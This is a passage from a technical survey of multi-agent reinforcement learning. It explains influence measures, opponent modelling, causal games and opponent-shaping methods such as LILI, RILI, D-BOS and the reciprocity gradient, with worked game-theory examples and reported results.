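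A has more return influence on the contrarian than on tit-for-tat, but this difference doesn't help A choose, because A should never cooperate with the contrarian. As long as A keeps mixing, one act of cooperation raises tit-for-tat's return by 1.04 and the contrarian's by 2.96. Both gain 2 immediately. In the next round, tit-for-tat cooperates and loses 1, while the contrarian defects and gains 1.

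### A threat that nobody has tested

Finally, suppose B plays grim trigger, cooperating until A defects and then defecting forever. A and B have both cooperated for 100 rounds.

A's observed influence is zero because its action has never varied. A model of B that A fits to these 100 rounds is no better, because A never defected in them. Any prediction of how B would respond to defection is an extrapolation, and the simplest extrapolation is that B would go on cooperating. A would therefore expect 0 a round from defecting. It would actually get 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of −48 at $\gamma = 0.96$, compared with −25 from continued cooperation.

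Starting from a list of known types doesn't solve the problem. An unconditional cooperator and a grim-trigger player would both always produce the same 100 rounds of cooperation, so the record doesn't change A's initial odds between them. If these are the only two types, A should risk a defection only if it thinks the probability of grim trigger is below about 52%. A would lose much less by testing if the alternative to an unconditional cooperator were tit-for-tat, because it could restore cooperation afterwards. Testing would then be worthwhile even if A thought tit-for-tat was 96% likely.

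The basic version of the social influence reward is computed directly from B's policy, which would reveal the threat. But the reward would still be zero, because A never defects. Empowerment would be 1 bit, because it depends on what A could do.

A might also infer the threat from B's goals. If A defects and B expects A to keep defecting, B gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. A can therefore expect retaliation from a B that cares about its own reward, even though A has never seen B retaliate. This inference can fail if B learned its policy by trial and error. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) trained agents that learned something close to tit-for-tat in this game. After a while, their training games consisted only of mutual cooperation, and the agents became less likely to retaliate. Without practice, a learner may lose the ability to carry out a threat, even one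 that would serve its goals.

The table lists the results. Its return column gives the largest change that a single move by A makes to B's return, with $\gamma = 0.96$ in the repeated games.

| Opponent | A's action influence | A's effect on B's return | What a fitted policy model predicts | A's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, 60% heads | 0 | 2 | Heads with probability 0.6 | Heads, for 0.2 a round |
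| One-shot dilemma, sure defector | 0 | 2 | Defects | Defect |
| Repeated dilemma, tit-for-tat (A mixes) | 1 bit | 1.04 | Copies A's last move | Cooperate if $\gamma > 1/2$ |
| Repeated dilemma, contrarian (A mixes) | 1 bit | 2.96 | Reverses A's last move | Always defect |
| Repeated dilemma, unprovoked grim trigger | 0 observed | No data | Always cooperates (wrong) | Cooperate if $\gamma > 1/2$ |

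An influence score shows which agent affects the other and how strongly, but not why the affected agent responds. A score of one bit may come from a partner that returns favours or from one that punishes them. A strategy model gives agent A the rule by which agent B responds, which A can use to earn reward. But to decide which effects on B are worth producing, A also needs to know what both agents gain and lose, and how much it values B's outcomes.

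### What stays fixed when A acts differently

Every influence measure compares what happened with what would have happened if A had acted differently. The result depends on how B is allowed to respond to the change. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and A switches permanently to cooperating whatever B does. With $\gamma = 0.96$, A's return could be any of the following.

| What stays fixed | What B does | A's return |
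|---|---|---|
| B's policy | Goes on copying A, and so cooperates | −25 |
| B's learning rule | Gradually learns to defect | −65 |
| Only B's goals | Defects at once, since A no longer retaliates | −75 |

The middle figure assumes that B's probability of cooperating starts at 100% and falls by 10 percentage points each round. The social influence reward, total impact measurement and influence points hold B's policy fixed, while LOLA and other shaping methods hold its learning rule fixed. Game theory usually holds only B's goals fixed, so B is free to choose a new best response.

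The impact also depends on what A does later. Suppose A defects once against grim trigger and then goes back to its policy of cooperating. B loses 3 in that round, but it defects from then on and gets 0 a round, for a total of −3 instead of −25. The impact sample is therefore 22 in B's favour, but this depends on A continuing to cooperate with an agent that always defects. If A keeps defecting, B's total is −51.

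*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal way to separate changes that leave the other agents' policies alone from changes that lead them to choose new ones. It uses a causal game, a diagram with nodes for chance events, decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and the other arrows run from causes to effects. A second layer has a node for the rule behind each variable. The rule is a set of probabilities for a chance event and the agent's policy for a decision. Arrows between the rules show which ones an agent considers when it chooses its policy.

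A post-policy intervention changes something after the agents have chosen their policies, so they can respond only as those policies prescribe. If B is playing tit-for-tat and A defects once, B's retaliation is a post-policy effect, because it was already part of B's policy. A pre-policy intervention takes place before the agents choose, and they know about it, so they can pick different policies. For example, B might abandon tit-for-tat on learning that A will always cooperate.

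Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the original game, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}}$ the game after an intervention $\mathcal{I}$, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of policy combinations that rational agents might choose, such as the Nash equilibria. The possible probabilities of an outcome $x$ are then

$$\text{post-policy: } \{P^{\pi}(x_{\mathcal{I}}) : \pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M})\}, \qquad \text{pre-policy: } \{P^{\pi}(x_{\mathcal{I}}) : \pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{I}})\}$$

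The only difference is which game the agents had in mind when they chose their policies. Each answer is a set because a game may have several equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

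Suppose someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge. The firm keeps its hiring policy, so the worker's expected payoff depends on which equilibrium they were in. If the firm hires graduates, the expected payoff is 3.5. In other equilibria, nobody goes to university and the firm would reject any graduate who applied, so the expected payoff is −1.5.

If the firm knows that every worker has to go to university, it can change its hiring policy. It now can't infer anything about a worker's temperament from a degree. It expects to gain 0.5 by hiring and to lose 0.5 by rejecting, so it hires everyone, and the worker expects 3.5 whatever the hiring policy was before. Hammond and colleagues' own example of a pre-policy intervention is a public lottery that sends half of all workers to university. The firm again hires everyone, and the worker expects 4.25.

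Shaping falls between the two kinds of intervention, because a learner neither keeps its policy nor jumps to a new best response. Causal games leave out how agents reach their policies. Hammond and colleagues contrast them with settable systems, an earlier framework that explicitly represents the agents' optimisation procedures. This makes settable systems closer to what a shaping agent needs to model.

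### When only some agents know

Some agents may notice a change while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) shows that any such case breaks down into an ordered series of simple changes. Each agent chooses its policy after the last change it can see, and keeps that policy through the later ones.

In one example, a reward backfires. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection costs each of them 2 years in jail, and a lone cooperator gets 5 years while the defector goes free. Someone cuts the sentence for mutual cooperation from 1 year each to none, but tells only Alice. She now sees mutual cooperation as a second equilibrium, so she might cooperate or defect. If she does each half the time while Bob goes on defecting, their expected combined jail time rises from 4 years to 4.5.

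An agent may also gain by making its policy known to others. Mishra and colleagues treat commitment as an intervention on the leader's policy that the follower can see. In their example, the leader chooses top or bottom and the follower chooses left or right. Top pays the leader more than bottom whatever the follower does, so in equilibrium the leader plays top and gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom in advance, the follower switches from left to right, and the leader gets 3. A measure that held the follower's policy fixed would show only that bottom pays the leader less.

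### When one agent needs to know another's strategy

Causal games build on an older kind of diagram. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version with the same title, 2003) introduced these diagrams to make large games easier to solve. They show when an agent needs to know another's policy.

One decision strategically relies on another if a change in the rule for the second can make the best rule for the first stop being best. Koller and Milch describe a test for this that uses only the diagram. To check whether decision $D$ relies on decision $D'$:

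1. Add an imaginary node with an arrow into $D'$, to represent the choice of rule there.
2. Treat $D$ and everything its owner knows when making it as fixed.
3. Look for an open path from the imaginary node to a reward of that owner that $D$ can affect. If there is one, $D$ may rely on $D'$.

In their main example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the ocean view, so she considers poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, though not why, and can pay for a tree doctor. To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice needs to know when Bob would call the doctor. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy, because the tree's chance of survival depends on whether it is sick, not on how it got sick. Alice can therefore have a large influence on Bob even though he has no use for a model of her strategy.

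An agent sometimes needs to know another agent's policy to interpret a move it has just seen. In a simple card game, A looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and B sees only the bet. Suppose half the cards are high and A always bets on those. If A never bets on a low card, B can conclude from a bet that the card is high, but if A bets on every card, the chance of a high card is still one half after a bet.

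Strategic reliance differs from both action influence and return influence. In matching pennies, neither player influences the other's action, but each relies on the other because its best move depends on the other's policy. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, A's choice changes B's reward by 2, but B doesn't rely on A because defecting is B's best move whatever A's policy is.

The diagram alone cannot distinguish these two games, because in both, each player's reward depends on both moves. The test therefore reports a possible reliance in the prisoner's dilemma, although there is none. According to *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), the test is guaranteed never to miss a real reliance, but a positive result means only that some game with the same diagram has one.

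Hammond and colleagues extend the idea of relevance to the other rules in a game, including the payoffs. In the job market, a worker who knows the firm's hiring policy doesn't need to know its payoffs. This is why a strategy model can leave out the other agent's motives when that agent's policy is fixed. But the payoffs matter after a pre-policy intervention, because the firm uses them to choose its new policy.

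Knowing who relies on whom can also greatly reduce computation. Koller and Milch draw a relevance graph, with an arrow wherever one decision relies on another. A solver can then handle the decisions one at a time, except for those in the same cycle, which need solving together. They tested this on a game in which landowners along a new road decide what to build. With four plots, a standard solver would need a table of about $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ entries. By breaking the game into pairs of facing plots, they solved a 34-plot version in about an hour and 20 minutes.

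*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance graphs to explain why agents that learn separately often struggle. If two agents' decisions rely on each other, neither can settle its policy before the other does. One solution is to train the agents together. Liu and colleagues instead give one agent a guidance signal and an extra goal, which in their analysis removes this circular dependence. In the card game Hanabi, for example, they rewarded one player for following a human convention called "5 Save".

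With this guidance, separate learners did about as well as jointly trained ones in a navigation task, and as well or better in Hanabi. The extra reward does not explain all of the gain, because agents given the reward but not the module that processes the signal did notably worse on the main task. The results fit the graph analysis but don't test it directly, since the added module could help in other ways. The method also requires the designer to know in advance which variables affect which.

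### Does a complete opponent model make influence measures redundant?

If A knows B's complete policy, it can look up the probability of each of B's actions after each of A's possible moves. The social influence reward uses only these probabilities and A's own policy, so A could calculate its action influence without further observation. Jaques and colleagues' third version works similarly, with a learned model in place of the true policy. A can't work out B's policy from this value alone, because tit-for-tat and its opposite can both give 1 bit of influence.

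This objection is correct for action influence when B responds directly to A's move. Other kinds of influence require information that B's policy doesn't contain.

| Influence on | What A needs besides B's policy |
|---|---|
| B's action one step later | How the environment and B's memory change in between |
| B's later states | The environment's transition probabilities |
| B's return | The transition probabilities and B's rewards |
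| B's learning | B's learning rule and how it stores its policy |
| B's choice of a new policy | B's goals, and which equilibrium the agents will reach |

Jaques and colleagues note that because their agents predict an action one step ahead, the learned model also has to represent the environment's transitions and parts of the other agent's internal state. Two learners can also have identical policies and still respond differently to shaping, as the comparison of LOLA and POLA showed.

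The objection also assumes that the model is complete, but an incomplete model can still predict very well. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and A cooperates with B in 99% of rounds. A model that always predicts that B will cooperate will be right 99% of the time, yet it implies that A has no influence on B, when A's move completely determines B's next one. Training a model for accuracy puts little weight on rare cases. Measuring influence at least directs attention to them, though it requires the same observations of what happens when A defects.

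Another reason to measure influence directly is that it can take far fewer rounds than modelling a strategy. Suppose B's policy depends on the last five rounds, so there are 1,024 possible situations. To estimate B's probability of cooperating in each one with a standard error of 5 percentage points, A might need about 100 observations per situation, or 102,400 rounds, even if all the situations were equally common. If A chooses its moves at random, it can estimate their average effect on B's next move with the same standard error in about 400 rounds. The average will miss some effects, such as one that reverses depending on what a third agent does. But it may be all A needs, just as the Mars rover needed to know only how likely its plan was to arrive at each time.

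Pieroth and colleagues describe influence diagrams and influence-based abstraction as attempts to search over influences instead of strategies where that is simpler. They add that such detailed models are often hard to build and solve, which is one reason they measure influence with a single number for each pair of agents.

If B's policy changes, A's estimates of action influence and its strategy model both go out of date. For example, if B switches from tit-for-tat to unconditional defection, it stops responding to A's actions. A can relearn the influence estimate faster because it is one average effect rather than 1,024 probabilities. Some influence does not depend on B's policy. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, A's choice changes B's reward by 2 whatever B does.

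A complete strategy model is more useful when A's own options change. If the Mars rover gains the ability to ask for help, it can immediately calculate a new forecast from the satellite's full policy. If it had only the old forecast, it would have to start measuring again.

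## Agents that model a strategy in order to change it

To change another agent's strategy on purpose, an agent needs an estimate of that strategy and some idea of how its own behaviour will alter it. Let $z^i$ be the other agent's strategy in the $i$-th encounter and $\tau^i$ what the agent experienced in it, including its own actions. The two parts are then

$$\hat{z}^{\,i} = m(\tau^1, \dots, \tau^{i-1}), \qquad z^{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

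The function $m$ is an opponent model, and $f$ describes influence. Jaques and colleagues' agents also used a learned model of others to calculate influence, but they earned reward for the influence itself. Most of the systems below influence other agents only to earn ordinary reward.

### LILI: learning how a strategy shifts

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the example of a self-driving car that brakes for no visible reason. The driver behind may slow down the first time and overtake at the next meeting. Their method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), assumes that the other agent keeps one strategy during an encounter and changes it only between encounters. It has three parts:

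1. An encoder network reads the agent's own states, actions and rewards from the last encounter and compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z^i$. This is a prediction of the strategy the other agent will use next. The true strategy is never available as a training label, so a decoder network has to predict the next encounter's states and rewards from $z^i$. The two networks train together to maximise

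$$\sum_i \sum_t \log p\big(r_t^i,\, s_{t+1}^i \,\big|\, z^i, a_t^i, s_t^i\big)$$

2. The agent's policy takes the prediction as an extra input, $\pi(a \mid s, z^i)$, so it can respond differently to different strategies.
3. The agent learns this policy by maximising its reward over many encounters, $\sum_i \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\big(\sum_t R(s_t, z^i)\big)$. It can therefore accept a worse result now if this leads the other agent to a more convenient strategy later.

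The encoder serves as both $m$ and $f$. Its input includes what the agent did last time, so it predicts both the other agent's strategy and that agent's reaction.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version that maximised only the current encounter's reward. It had the same kind of strategy model, but its objective gave it no reason to influence the other agent, so comparing the two versions shows what influence adds. In one simulation, the agent chased a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. The version trained only on current reward followed the target accurately. Full LILI alternated between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target close to the agent's starting point, so the agent had less far to travel.

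LILI's final reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for SAC, a standard learning algorithm with no strategy model. The reward fell to −1.72 when the target's steps varied randomly by as much as their average size. When the target reacted to the last 11 encounters instead of the last one, LILI's reward was −4.49, not much better than SAC's.

The main physical test was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker could aim left, middle or right, and always switched to a new direction, away from where the blocker had just finished. SAC blocked 44% of the last 100 shots and LILI blocked 91%. The blocker also earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. Against the short-sighted version of LILI, the striker aimed equally often in each direction, but full LILI drew 41% of shots to the left. The maximum was 50%, because the striker never repeated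 a direction. The blocker could reach it by finishing slightly to the right of the puck each time, which would make the striker alternate between left and middle.

The short-sighted version also played an expert human and blocked 29 of 40 shots, while SAC blocked 18. Full LILI was too brittle for human opponents because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and it failed more often when people's shots were imperfect. It also used these off-centre blocks to steer the striker, so learning to influence the striker may have caused this weakness. The human test therefore supports LILI's strategy model, but does not show that LILI can influence people.

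### Robots that influence people

A strategy that keeps changing is hard to learn, so Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained the agent to make the other one settle down. Their method, SILI, replaces the task reward $r$ with

$$(1-\beta)\, r - \beta\, d(z^i, z^{i-1})$$

where $d$ is the distance between the last two predicted strategies. Influence here helps the strategy model by giving it less to keep track of.

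In one simulated game, a speaker used a code to tell the agent which goal to go to, and changed the code at random unless the agent walked near the speaker. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 encounters, and then learned the code. LILI briefly made the detour after about 1,250 encounters, but abandoned it because it lowered the task reward at first. All of these tests used simulated partners with simple rules, and some real partners may have no stable strategy that an agent can lead them to.

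LILI and SILI both assume that every partner reacts by the same rules. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gives the encoder the last four encounters instead of one, so it can recognise which rules a partner is following. When the robot meets a new kind of partner, it retrains the encoder and decoder and reuses behaviour it has already learned.

In the study, a robot arm could push each of four coloured blocks a different distance across a table before a person stacked them into a tower. The person did not know which stacking order the robot was rewarded for. Over 35 towers, the robot's reward rose and settled with RILI but fluctuated with SILI, even with people who followed a building rule that the robot had not trained on. SILI often left all the blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them in no particular order.

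The study had only 18 participants, and the researchers told each of them which building rule to follow because they expected everyone to build from the bottom up otherwise. The study therefore shows that a robot can discover and use a person's rule, but it gives little evidence of how people adapt when left to themselves. In a follow-up, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), people chose their own way of avoiding the robot in a virtual game of tag, and RILI again earned more reward than earlier methods. Parekh and Losey also proved a lower bound on RILI's expected reward with new partners, which holds with high probability if those partners come from the same distribution as the ones it has already interacted with.

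A person's belief about a robot may change more slowly than their strategy. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models a driver's short-term strategy in repeated lane changes separately from their longer-term belief about the robot. The belief is difficult to infer because it affects the driver's actions only through the strategy.

### Changing what others believe

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, or D-BOS, applies to games in which players have hidden roles. The agent tries to change what each observer believes about its role. It assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in type-based reasoning, but here the agent simulates the observers' inference about itself. To do this, it must also estimate what each observer thinks it can see.

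Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is a spy. Spies reject a proposed team 60% of the time, and loyal players do so 30% of the time. After the player rejects two teams, the observer's estimate rises to 80%. If spies rejected teams only 50% of the time, and the observer knew this, the same two rejections would raise the estimate to just 74%.

D-BOS calculates this kind of effect by differentiating through $k$ successive updates. A separate network learns how much reward the agent can expect when observers hold particular beliefs, and the agent adjusts its policy to encourage the beliefs that lead to more reward. The agent will usually gain by hiding its role from enemies, and may gain by revealing it to allies. An earlier method, Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), instead rewards deception at every step.

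The derivatives are largest when the observer is unsure. If there are two roles and an observer gives one of them probability $b$, the belief's sensitivity to a change in the log-probability of an action is $b(1-b)$. This is 0.16 at a belief of 80% but only 0.01 at 99%, so the derivatives give almost no guidance to an agent that everyone has identified.

The table compares D-BOS with BBM and plain PPO in three games. In Avalon, spies try to sabotage missions without giving themselves away. In Rescue-the-General, one agent tries to kill a general before four others can complete a rescue. The third game is a version of the Coin Game with three observers.

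| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.3% | 10.1% | −4.96 |
| BBM | 24.3% | 4.7% | −5.31 |
| D-BOS, 1 update | 36.3% | 18.5% | −5.00 |
| D-BOS, 3 updates | 42.3% | 20.5% | −5.01 |
| D-BOS, 5 updates | 41.3% | 6.6% | −4.23 |

Many of these differences are uncertain. The standard error is 13.8 percentage points for the 20.5% and 0.85 for the best Coin Game result. The clearest gain came from a better model of the observers. The versions in the table use the agent's own view as a stand-in for what every observer thinks it sees. When D-BOS estimated this separately for each observer in Avalon, its win rate rose to 55.7% with one update and 50.7% with three, a much larger improvement than looking further ahead produced.

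Looking too far ahead hurt performance in Rescue-the-General, where five updates did worse than plain PPO. The paper attributes this to errors that build up in the simulated beliefs. It proves that if each log-probability is off by at most $\epsilon$, the total error in the belief is at most $2k\epsilon$ after $k$ updates. With two roles and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the estimated chance that the observer suspects a spy could be wrong by up to 5 percentage points after one update and 25 after five. The opponents were trained alongside D-BOS, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents. The experiments left out LOLA and M-FOS because they require too much computation, so it is unclear whether beliefs are a better target than parameters.

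### Influence through reputation

An agent can also influence others through what third parties hear about it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one agent at a time decides how much to give to another. The recipient then rates the giver, and later givers can see the ratings. Each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by $c$ and raises the recipient's by $b$, where $b > c$.

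Suppose A gives to B, B rates A, and C later reads A's reputation before deciding how much to give to A. If $g_A$ and $g_C$ are the two gifts, $\sigma_B$ is B's rating and $s_A$ is A's reputation, the value to A of giving slightly more is

$$-c + b\; \frac{\partial g_C}{\partial s_A}\; \frac{\partial s_A}{\partial \sigma_B}\; \frac{\partial \sigma_B}{\partial g_A}$$

With $c = 1$, $b = 3$ and derivatives of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, this is $-1 + 1.08 = 0.08$, so A gains little from being generous. If two later givers respond in the same way, it is 1.16. A's best policy also depends on B's reputation. If B has a bad reputation and the community disapproves of helping such agents, the last derivative is negative and A should give nothing.

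In a longer chain, A's rating of B may affect how C treats B, and so how B rates C, before A meets C. The number of such chains grows very quickly with the number of agents. The reciprocity gradient adds up their effects by running backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, through a simulated episode.

This requires differentiable models of the other agents. The learner fits networks to their past gifts and ratings, using only public observations, then freezes the networks while it improves its own policy. Its influence estimates are the slopes of its strategy models. A model can predict gifts accurately and still have the wrong slopes, particularly if the reputations in its data hardly varied.

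In the hardest test, the learner had to decide both how to give and how to rate. One of the other two agents never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation reference, the same as when it could read the others' policies directly. TD3, a standard algorithm, and LR2, which rewards agents for having a good reputation, both learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

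When Lin and colleagues removed repeat meetings, so that agents could influence each other only through reputation, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. The learner still gave selectively but rated everyone the same. The other agents in these experiments followed fixed rules. The learner changed their behaviour by changing the reputations they saw, and did not have to shape how they learned.

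### Partner models that nobody designed

All the systems above have a component that represents other agents. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether an ordinary recurrent network would develop such a representation by itself. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup for a shared reward. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could not see these speeds directly, but an extra action let it set its partner's task.

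The agent trained with PPO on the shared reward alone. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded its memory during games with 46 partners to find out what it had learned about them. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict a partner's speed from the recordings. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner, which is what one would expect if the network was building up a model of that partner.

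One comparison agent trained with a single partner, and its memory contained less information about speed. Another trained with the full range of partners but could not assign tasks, and its memory contained the least, so meeting varied partners was not enough to produce this model. Being able to assign tasks gave the agent a reason to learn which partners were good at which tasks, and may also have given it better evidence, since it could try a partner on both.

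The agent used what it had learned to get partners to spend more time on their faster task. When a partner's speeds swapped halfway through an episode, the agent reassigned the work and soup production recovered.

A further experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues complicates the conclusion. They trained "blind" agents, which could not see their partners, with partners that varied in how reliably they prepared ingredients. These agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. The partners had only one task, so the agent could not choose a task for them, but their ability can still affect what the agent itself should do. The condition for a partner model to emerge may therefore be that knowing the partner changes the agent's best action, with control over the partner as one strong example.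 Overcooked was the only environment tested, and directly setting a partner's task is an unusually simple form of influence.

### Cooperation from learning to adapt

A strategy model can also make the agent using it easier to influence. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this effect to get cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without building in any shaping method. Their payoffs are each 2 higher than those used earlier, so mutual cooperation earns 1 a round and mutual defection earns 0.

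Each learner was a recurrent network that could remember a whole 100-round game. It played half its games against another learner and half against fixed policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Its input didn't identify which kind of opponent it was facing, so it had to infer this from the moves.

In a simplified case, a fixed opponent has one random probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates and another after the learner defects. Ignoring discounting, cooperation gives the learner a higher payoff only if the first probability exceeds the second by more than one half, which happens one time in eight. A learner that could not tell its opponents apart would therefore do best to defect against all of them, while one that can identify its opponent during the game can cooperate with the few that reward it.

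Weis and colleagues then traced the route to cooperation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify each opponent and move to a best response within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's tendency to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms.
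3. They took two extortionate agents and trained them against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a game, and the updates between games reinforced the change until both cooperated.

Training with the mixed pool from the start also led to cooperation. Each learner adapts within a game much as a naive learner does over many updates, while training between games rewards it for exploiting that kind of adaptation in others. Each agent is therefore both shaper and learner, whereas M-FOS separates these roles and LOLA has to assume a learning rule for the other agent.

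The learners ended up defecting instead of cooperating when they didn't need to identify their opponents, either because the researchers told them who they were playing or because the researchers left out the fixed policies. A learner that already knows its opponent has less reason to react to that opponent's moves, so the opponent has less opportunity to shape its behaviour.

Two learning methods produced these results, and they represent the other agent differently. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a network to predict the whole course of a game. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible action, so its strategy model also estimates influence within the game. The other method, a standard algorithm called A2C, has no explicit model of strategy or influence. Neither method calculates how one agent's behaviour will affect the other's training. Instead, the agents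 learn to exploit adaptation by trial and error.

A2C was less reliable. Its extortionate agent earned about 1.25 a round from the frozen agent, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, while the agent trained with the first method earned about 0.9. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later resumed defecting.
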